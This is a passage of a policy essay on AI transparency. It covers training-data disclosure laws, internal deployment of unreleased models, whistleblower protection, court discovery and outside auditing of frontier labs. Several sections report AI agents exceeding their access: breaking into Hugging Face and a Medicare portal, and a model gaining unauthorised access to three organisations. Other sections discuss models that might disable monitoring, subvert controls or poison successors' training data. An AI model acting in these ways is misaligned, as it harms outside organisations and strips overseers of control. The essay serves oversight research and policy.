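| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Some of Google's gaps may arise because it tends to cover a whole family of models with one document. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026, at least seven months after Gemini 3 came out. The lab found no summary from IBM or Writer, even though the law requires one and the two companies had two of the three highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

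The grades mainly measure how well a company filled in the form. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness while disclosing little, because it trains only on licensed data and the template requires hardly any detail about that. The January scoring could also have been more independent, since one researcher graded each summary and a second then checked the grades with the first. But some of the lab's findings don't depend on grading. As of August, no company had named the websites it crawled. The lab also found wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did.

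Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer can receive a second request under threat of a fine.

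The AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the template properly, but not whether a particular book or photograph was in the data. Even with vigorous enforcement, rights holders would have to find that out themselves.

### xAI's lawsuit and the objections to disclosure

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and is too vague to follow. In its motion to suspend the law, xAI said the disclosures would give competitors "a roadmap" (quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

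Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in early March 2026. He considered the summaries probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than political speech. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

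A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and hadn't ruled ten days later. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, so the constitutional questions could stay open for a long time. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law does little to answer that, since it doesn't define how detailed a summary must be.

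The trade-secret objection has some force. Models differ in large part because of how their developers choose and mix data, and xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. California seems to have the stronger argument, at least as companies now interpret the law. xAI's own California disclosure names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. A competitor would learn almost nothing from it, though an illustrator also couldn't tell from it whether her work was used. If California insists on more detail, xAI's objection will become stronger.

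Developers can also object that the work is burdensome and the instructions are unclear. In January Google and OpenAI said they were still working to understand the EU requirements. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, from Tech Policy Press, replies that if small organisations can complete the form without being overburdened, well-funded companies can too. That answers the complaint about burden, but frontier companies may still have more to lose, because a list of crawled sites could help rights holders sue them. This risk doesn't justify an exemption, since one purpose of the EU rule is to help people enforce their rights.

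The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the institute's brief supporting the law, argues that transparency laws can break companies' monopoly on information about their systems. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, comparing these policies to nutrition labels for food and arguing that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The EU summaries support this criticism so far, because companies have filled in the boxes but the people the rule was meant to help still can't act on the answers.

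### A summary, an index or an answer on request

A more detailed summary would help large publishers most. The EU's list of the top 10% of domain names would probably cover most of the crawled text, because a small share of sites holds much of the web's content. But an illustrator's personal website would almost certainly not be on the list.

A searchable index would help her, and it is technically possible. In 2025, Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, released a tool that matches its open models' output to passages in their trillions of tokens of training data. But if a closed model had a public index, rivals could query the index in bulk and reconstruct the list of sources. An index of people's names would also be a privacy problem.

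As a compromise, the Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders on request whether they crawled a particular domain, but this is voluntary. A law could require companies to answer, but only to people who can prove they control the domain, for example by placing a file on it. Rivals would then learn only about their own sites. The main weakness is that copies of a work are often on other people's sites, including pirate ones, so a negative answer wouldn't prove that the company hadn't used the work.

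The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Congress in July 2025, would let copyright holders who believe in good faith that a company used their work obtain a subpoena for its training records. If the company didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require companies to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. Either bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

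The TRAIN Act's design is more practical. Hardly any company could list every copyrighted work in a web crawl, since copyright automatically covers almost everything people write. A subpoena covers only the works someone asks about. It also addresses the problem Cen and colleagues described, where a challenger needs the evidence to justify requesting it. The challenger would still need some grounds for suspicion, which a public list of domains could provide, so the two remedies would work well together.

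Neither bill is much use to safety researchers, who want to know how developers filter training data and how much of it overlaps with test questions. A public answer about overlap would often be enough. A company could state which benchmarks it searched for, how it searched and how much it found, without revealing where the rest of its data came from. A detailed description of a filter for biological threats is more sensitive, because the list of removed material would show an attacker what to look for. The developer should give that description in confidence to a government testing body and publish a short statement of which dangers the filter covers.

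Companies also face different documentation requirements in different places. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global AI data framework in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*, and suggested that an agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law start the process. The framework would set common definitions and standards for recording where training data came from and how companies use it. It would also promote ways to share data, such as data trusts, model contracts and marketplaces for anonymised data, so that countries with few AI companies could build their own systems. Common standards would let a rights holder in Kenya read the same document as one in France. But the framework still seems to be only a proposal, and a standard that every government could accept might well be weaker than the EU's.

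### Synthetic and user data

Companies could use synthetic data, which AI models generate, to get around all of these rules. A company could train one model on disputed books, have it write new text, train a second model on that text and truthfully report that the second model's data was synthetic. On synthetic data, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether they used it. The EU template requires them to name the models that produced the data, if those models are on the market, and to give some information about any others. The Commission cites the risk of circumvention as one reason for this requirement.

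This works only if a reader can trace synthetic data back to its original sources. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, but the Dublin lab looked for summaries for three GPT-5.6 models and found only one. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" that it doesn't name. A stricter rule would require a company to describe the data used to train its own unreleased models as if it had used that data directly. The company couldn't do the same for another company's model, but it could at least name the model.

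User data needs different treatment, because a searchable index of it would expose private conversations. Users mainly need to know whether a company trains on their conversations by default, since when, and how to stop it. The EU form has two questions on this, one about interactions with the model itself and one about the company's other products and services. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Both answers may be correct, since few people could have used GPT-6 Astra before its release. But someone who read only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats. A single question about conversations with any of the company's models would prevent that.

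## Finding out about unreleased models and unreported problems

A training data summary describes a model that is already on the market, so readers can at least compare the two. But a company can also train a model and use it internally without telling anyone outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working system available only inside the organisation that built it. Undisclosed internal deployment is the hardest part of the information gap to close, because outsiders have nothing to examine and may not know the model exists.

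### Why internal models are hard to see

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own, all without needing the company's cooperation. Outsiders get no such information about an internal model unless something goes wrong outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal.

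Internal models can also be riskier than public versions of the same model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other models, and staff may be able to change its instructions. An employee with the right permissions could make it cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

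Internal models also help build later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that a misaligned or compromised model in this position could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or poison its successors' training data. People might then use a released model with a fault that came from an internal model they had never heard of.

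Most duties under the AI laws begin when a company releases a model, but regulators of other dangerous technologies start earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send their trial plans to the regulator before testing drugs on people.

### How far internal models lead public ones

No company publishes a regular measure of this lead. The best evidence comes from results that companies announce and credit to unreleased models. OpenAI's work in mathematics gives an unusually clear series of dates.

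| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI publishes ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model |
| 1–2 September | OpenAI sets a newer internal model to work on famous open problems |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra goes on the EU market |
| 5 September | The newer model solves the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes 722 more manuscripts from an internal model that it is still working to release |

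Going by the August results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the public was about a month behind OpenAI. By the time customers could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI already had a model that it described as more capable, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a "step change in performance" led it to try the problem. The agents needed about 88 hours, so we know the model was running before Astra's launch.

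The October announcement links to the Navier–Stokes work and seems to concern the same model. If so, OpenAI was ahead of the public by at least five weeks, and in fact by longer, since it must have had the model for some time before trying it on these problems.

Other leads have been longer. When an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an OpenAI researcher said the company didn't plan to release that level of mathematical ability for several months (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). According to a statement Willison quoted at the time, people at frontier labs usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else". A lead of one to several months therefore seems a fair estimate, though the evidence comes mostly from one company and one subject.

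For researchers who need a model's weights, this delay adds to the open-weight lag, which Epoch AI estimates has averaged four months since January 2026. The total is therefore five months or more.

The lead in ability is harder to measure than the lead in time. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes in at least half of attempts, counted in the time a human would need. Bello (2026) notes in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A better internal model might therefore get nearly the same score.

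### What the mathematics release revealed

The October release shows how much a company can reveal about a model without letting anyone use it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so it published results on about one in eleven. Without the total, readers couldn't have told even roughly how often the model succeeded.

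OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also announced computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing involved. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service, which is a warning that impressive results needn't require much computing. The announcement didn't cover the model's safety tests or its other uses inside the company.

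Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Even so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Bello notes that, on its collaborators' advice, the company released roughly half the results unconfirmed. Claims that an internal model is safe, or that it can't hack a particular kind of system, are harder to check because no proof checker can verify them.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, both mathematicians, had worked together on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions, a question that the published material couldn't answer and only OpenAI's own records could settle. According to Willison, OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model hadn't looked up user data, but Buckmaster says the company didn't answer his question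 about training.

### Whom to ask, and about what

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company, demands information, checks whether the company complies and then enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment makes the first step difficult. To show that the law applies, the regulator needs to know how much compute the company used, what the model can do and what it is for, but the regulator often can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

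They illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know which developer to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody, so a company could run a powerful internal system for years without triggering the ban.

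New York's RAISE Act helps establish whom to ask. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years. The resulting register will identify companies but not their internal models. California has no such register.

To help officials know what to ask about, both states require large developers to send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the offices that receive incident reports. The summaries are normally due every three months, although SB 53 lets a developer set another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. They should at least give officials a regular reason to discuss internal models with the company.

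They have some serious weaknesses. Developers send summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials a way to verify the summaries. A developer's safety framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively" or how much a model must change before the company has to disclose more. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it could be very different, even if the company considered each change too small to report. A three-month interval is also long compared with the leads in the mathematics example, and a model could go from first internal use to public release between two summaries.

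The EU's code of practice ties some updates to changes in a model's abilities rather than to fixed dates, but the company still judges whether a change matters. The code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. For a model the company keeps internal, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, plus reports of any serious incidents.

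It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers internal models, but Kwon and Casper think it usually does. Under the act, a company that supplies a system for its "own use" in the EU puts it into service, and a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that using AI to speed up commercial development shouldn't qualify. Even on this reading, the act might not cover a model that a company runs only in California.

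The AI Office is now testing how far the law applies. It asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the act applies. Formal investigations could begin in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the act is found not to apply, the EU's broad definition of an incident will do little to expose problems with internal models.

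A better rule could be based on what a model does. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions track risk well, but a regulator would have to trust the company's answers. A threshold for the total compute a model uses while running would be easier to verify, though it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. The rule could combine the two by requiring companies to register any model that crosses the threshold, then using their answers about its use to determine how much more they must report.

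### Four kinds of information to report

Neither state's law specifies what a good summary of internal risk contains. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) offers a list. The list covers any model that a company uses to do AI research, generate training data, test other models or maintain core systems, even if the public can use the model too. This scope is wider than Kwon and Casper's definition, and it stops a company from avoiding the duty by selling a restricted version.

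| Kind | What the company would disclose | What it could keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ, scores on tests of AI research, and share of internal computing they use | Exact computing figures, and news of a model family for a short time |
| Usage | Their tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | The particular training systems they work on, and details of their autonomy |
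| Safeguards | Monitoring and controls, attempts to defeat them, and results of misalignment tests | How particular monitors work, and known weaknesses |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour, and how the company reviews its rules | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

The company would publish a general report and send a fuller one to a regulator or a trusted outside evaluator. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. A separate report is better than a section in a model's system card, because companies publish system cards only when they release something. When little had changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its earlier safety case, which would keep the work manageable.

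For companies unwilling to disclose everything, the paper gives priority to four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The last is probably the most valuable. A regulator could follow the number each quarter, and a steep fall would suggest that people were losing track of how the company builds its next model. The measure would need a fixed definition of "review", since a company could otherwise count hundreds of changes that an engineer approved at a glance.

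The paper acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That deterrent works only if the truth eventually comes out, which for an internal model would most likely happen through an employee or a court.

### Employees who speak up

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable while government oversight is weak, but that confidentiality agreements silence them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't regulated.

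The letter came weeks after reports that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism of risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who go public after other channels fail.

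California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers at AI developers some protection. A developer may not stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, or punish them for doing so. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

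SB 53's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice that an internal agent has disabled its monitoring may not qualify, and neither would a contractor. Other Californian employees still have the state's general protection for reporting suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous practice may be legal. Second, SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist or an independent expert. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent whistleblower protections in RAISE.

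The EU has a wider channel, an online tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any EU language, and to answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the act, including, in some circumstances, those who go public. However, most staff of the leading companies work in the United States. They can use the tool, but European law may not help them much if an American employer identifies and dismisses them.

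A federal law would cover more of them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. This would include some conduct that is dangerous but legal. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company couldn't use an employment agreement to waive these rights. Like the two training data bills, this one will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January 2027.

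Several employees of frontier AI companies spoke out as they left in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

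Such warnings attract attention, and Robinson's carries extra weight because it came from someone who knew how the company wrote the documents outsiders rely on. But a regulator can't do much with a judgement about culture. It needs to know which test the company skipped or which log to request. Confidentiality agreements cover that kind of detail, which may be why a departing employee speaks only in general terms.

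Even good legal protection usually compensates whistleblowers only after they have lost their jobs, and in a small field they may reasonably worry about finding another. If a project is secret within the company, only a handful of people can report it, and the company can guess who did. This could get worse as AI systems take over more research, because fewer employees will see any given decision. California must publish anonymised figures on whistleblower reports from January 2027, but a low number could mean either that little is wrong or that staff don't trust the channel.

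### What courts can extract

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, can cover internal messages, test results, source code, training data and usage logs, so the other side sees original records rather than a summary written by the company. Witnesses must also answer questions under oath. For example, a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed that the company's former chief scientist had written a 52-page memo criticising its chief executive, Sam Altman, before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. The public learned of the memo two years later.

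A judge weighs how relevant the evidence is against the burden of producing it, and companies can contest both. Cen and colleagues describe this process in the *New York Times* case, which began in December 2023. After the newspapers' search results were lost, their lawyers asked OpenAI to confirm or deny a long list of statements about its training data. OpenAI refused because the list contained, by its count, nearly 500 million separate requests. The court's eventual solution was to search for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching sequences of six words. This method is workable but can miss paraphrases and articles that other sites republished without the original address.

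Evidence can also disappear. Companies update and retire models, so a model that caused harm may no longer exist when a court asks for it. In a Canadian immigration case, officials had deleted the relevant spreadsheets daily. By June 2025 the court in the *Times* case had ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds, and Altman called for a kind of "AI privilege". The privacy concern is reasonable, since most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute, but Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used such data for training.

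Evidence a plaintiff obtains often stays out of public view. Courts commonly issue protective orders that bar the parties from sharing confidential documents, and they may seal filings that quote those documents. Many cases never reach a public trial. Cen and colleagues find that when court-ordered disclosure exposed clear flaws in a system, the case often settled. The plaintiff may get a fair result without other people affected by the same flaw ever learning about it.

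Cen and colleagues propose a test to help judges resolve these disputes more consistently, using existing ideas such as proportionality and reasonable alternatives. For instance, a judge could order supervised testing when a company has good reason not to hand over its code. This would help plaintiffs who already have a case. But to sue, someone has to know they have been harmed and have grounds to blame a particular company, and people harmed by an internal model may have neither that knowledge nor those grounds. Services Australia couldn't have sued over the Medicare breach in July 2026, because it didn't learn of the breach until September.

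## Giving outside evaluators access

Whistleblowers and lawsuits usually bring out evidence after something has gone wrong. Outside evaluators can look for problems earlier if a company chooses, or is legally required, to give them access. Their findings depend on how much access they get, and a company that advertises an independent evaluation may have shown the evaluator very little.

### What each level of access can support

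Most outside tests of frontier models have relied on queries, in which the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Queries can prove that a model is able to give a dangerous answer but not that it is unable to, because a better prompt or better tools might get a different result. OpenAI points out that performance on long tasks also depends on the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. An evaluator with a poor harness will underestimate the model.

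A company can make queries more informative without handing over the model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided both the final version and a "railfree" one, along with access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness. A version without the usual safeguards lets an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or merely refuses.

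The next level is access to a model's internals, meaning its weights and the numbers it computes as it handles an input. Evaluators can then look for signs that the model has recognised a test or is processing something its answer doesn't mention. The methods are still immature, so finding no sign of deception is only weak evidence that there is none.

Evaluators who can also modify a model can train it to do the dangerous task. If the model still fails after a skilled team has tried this, the evaluators have much better evidence that it lacks the ability. They also learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, but not how the company uses the model.

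Outside evaluators need access to the company's records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

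| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model can write working attack code | The model can't write it |
| Model internals | The model recognised a particular test as a test | The model has no hidden goals |
| Ability to modify the model | The model fails at a task even after training for it | The company restricts who can use the model |
| Records and staff | Monitoring covered every internal system on the company's list | No system is missing from the list |

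A company can offer these kinds of access in any combination. For example, a regulator checking whether a company follows its safety framework may need the company's records but not its model weights.

### One claim at four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers of an audit how much the auditor took on trust. At AAL-1, which the paper considers the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more at the company as a whole. They take still less for granted at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions.

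Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier companies in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

To show how the four levels differ, the table applies them to the claim that a developer's model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Subversion here is undermining the company's means of aligning or controlling the model or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists the claim as one of four that a developer must be able to make to continue safely. Brundage and colleagues define the levels more generally, so the evidence in each row is only an illustration.

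| Level | What an auditor would need to see | What the auditor would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Results of tests on the model, and the company's summary of what its internal monitoring found | The summary is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Internal logs that the auditor selects, all monitoring alerts, incident records and interviews with staff | The logs are complete |
| AAL-3 | Records of all the company's computing, to match against the logs, and direct access to the systems that produce both | The company hasn't falsified the computing records |
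| AAL-4 | Measurements of computing that the company can't alter, and inspections of any site that could run the model | Nothing that the company could fake on a scale that matters |

It is hard to verify by sampling that agents have never attempted subversion. Suppose an auditor at AAL-2 reads 10,000 randomly chosen internal runs and finds no attempt. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 contain one. But OpenAI had billions of past agent runs to review when it found the Medicare breach, and at that rate even one billion runs could still contain almost 300,000 with an attempt. The auditor would need to search all the logs automatically, or the company would need to make a narrower claim, for example that no attempt had reached a sensitive system.

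The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every attempt. AAL-4 rules out deception by the company, but a model could still behave in ways that neither the company nor the auditor understands.

### Choosing the evaluator

Government institutes can handle classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate. Their authority varies widely. The EU's AI Office can require a company to let it evaluate a model, while Britain's institute needs the company's consent. The institutes also have few specialists for the number of models they might test, and they answer to politicians who may have their own reasons to hurry, delay or hide a result.

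Private auditors could add people faster, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that causes trouble. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also suggest a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and a new body that would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies. They want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work at organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in a larger auditing industry, but most of these proposals would restrict it.

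An evaluator that takes no fee can still lack full independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the forum's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back. Bak-Coleman concludes that the companies have captured these evaluations, but the loopholes don't prove this, since they show only what the standard would permit. The worry about future access is still serious. A conflict-of-interest form won't fix it, but a legal right to return would, and so would having someone other than the company assign the evaluators.

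Internal auditors have the most access. They are part of the company but report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving them unrestricted access to information, including code, logs and incident records. They can then check the controls around a model, such as limits on who can access its weights, and whether executives can override a decision not to release it. Listed companies and banks have had internal auditors for decades.

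An internal auditor is only as independent as the board, which is a particular worry in a company dominated by its founder. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Insiders can handle the most sensitive material, and the specialists add expertise and credibility. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but lets them decide how. Even a very good internal audit doesn't inform the public unless the company publishes the results or an outside auditor can check them.

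### The promises of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same level of access as its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. These "embedded" evaluators would work in a company's offices and on its systems but be employed by another organisation. The pledges accompanied a wider call, made in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

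Within a week, more than 100 researchers and other signatories set out what the promise should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to use several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, and no payment should depend on their findings. They should also be able to describe their access and the terms of their work. OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles of its own. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

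At the White House on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord formally named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

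For now the companies police themselves, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties. The accord also shares a weakness with the Illinois law, since the auditor checks a company only against the company's own controls. The reports go to the company's board, so the accord could add a lot of auditing without outsiders learning much.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. Under it, the government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, giving evaluators time to examine the stronger model first.

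David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established companies would benefit from the rules. The objection has some merit, because hosting evaluators burdens a small company more than it burdens Anthropic. A law could address this by covering only the developers closest to the frontier. It would also remove some of the pressure that worries Bak-Coleman, because a company couldn't turn evaluators away for writing an unwelcome report.

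### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, so readers can now compare the September pledge with actual terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample versions of the model saved during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, starting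 in early December. Goodfire, which specialises in model internals, will help monitor and debug training.

This is much more access than most outsiders have had, but it is less than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could easily deter an engineer who has noticed something odd but doesn't want to make a formal complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work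 exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. If they don't, the pilot will look more like a replacement for the pledge than a first step towards it.

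The terms illustrate the main choices in any access agreement.
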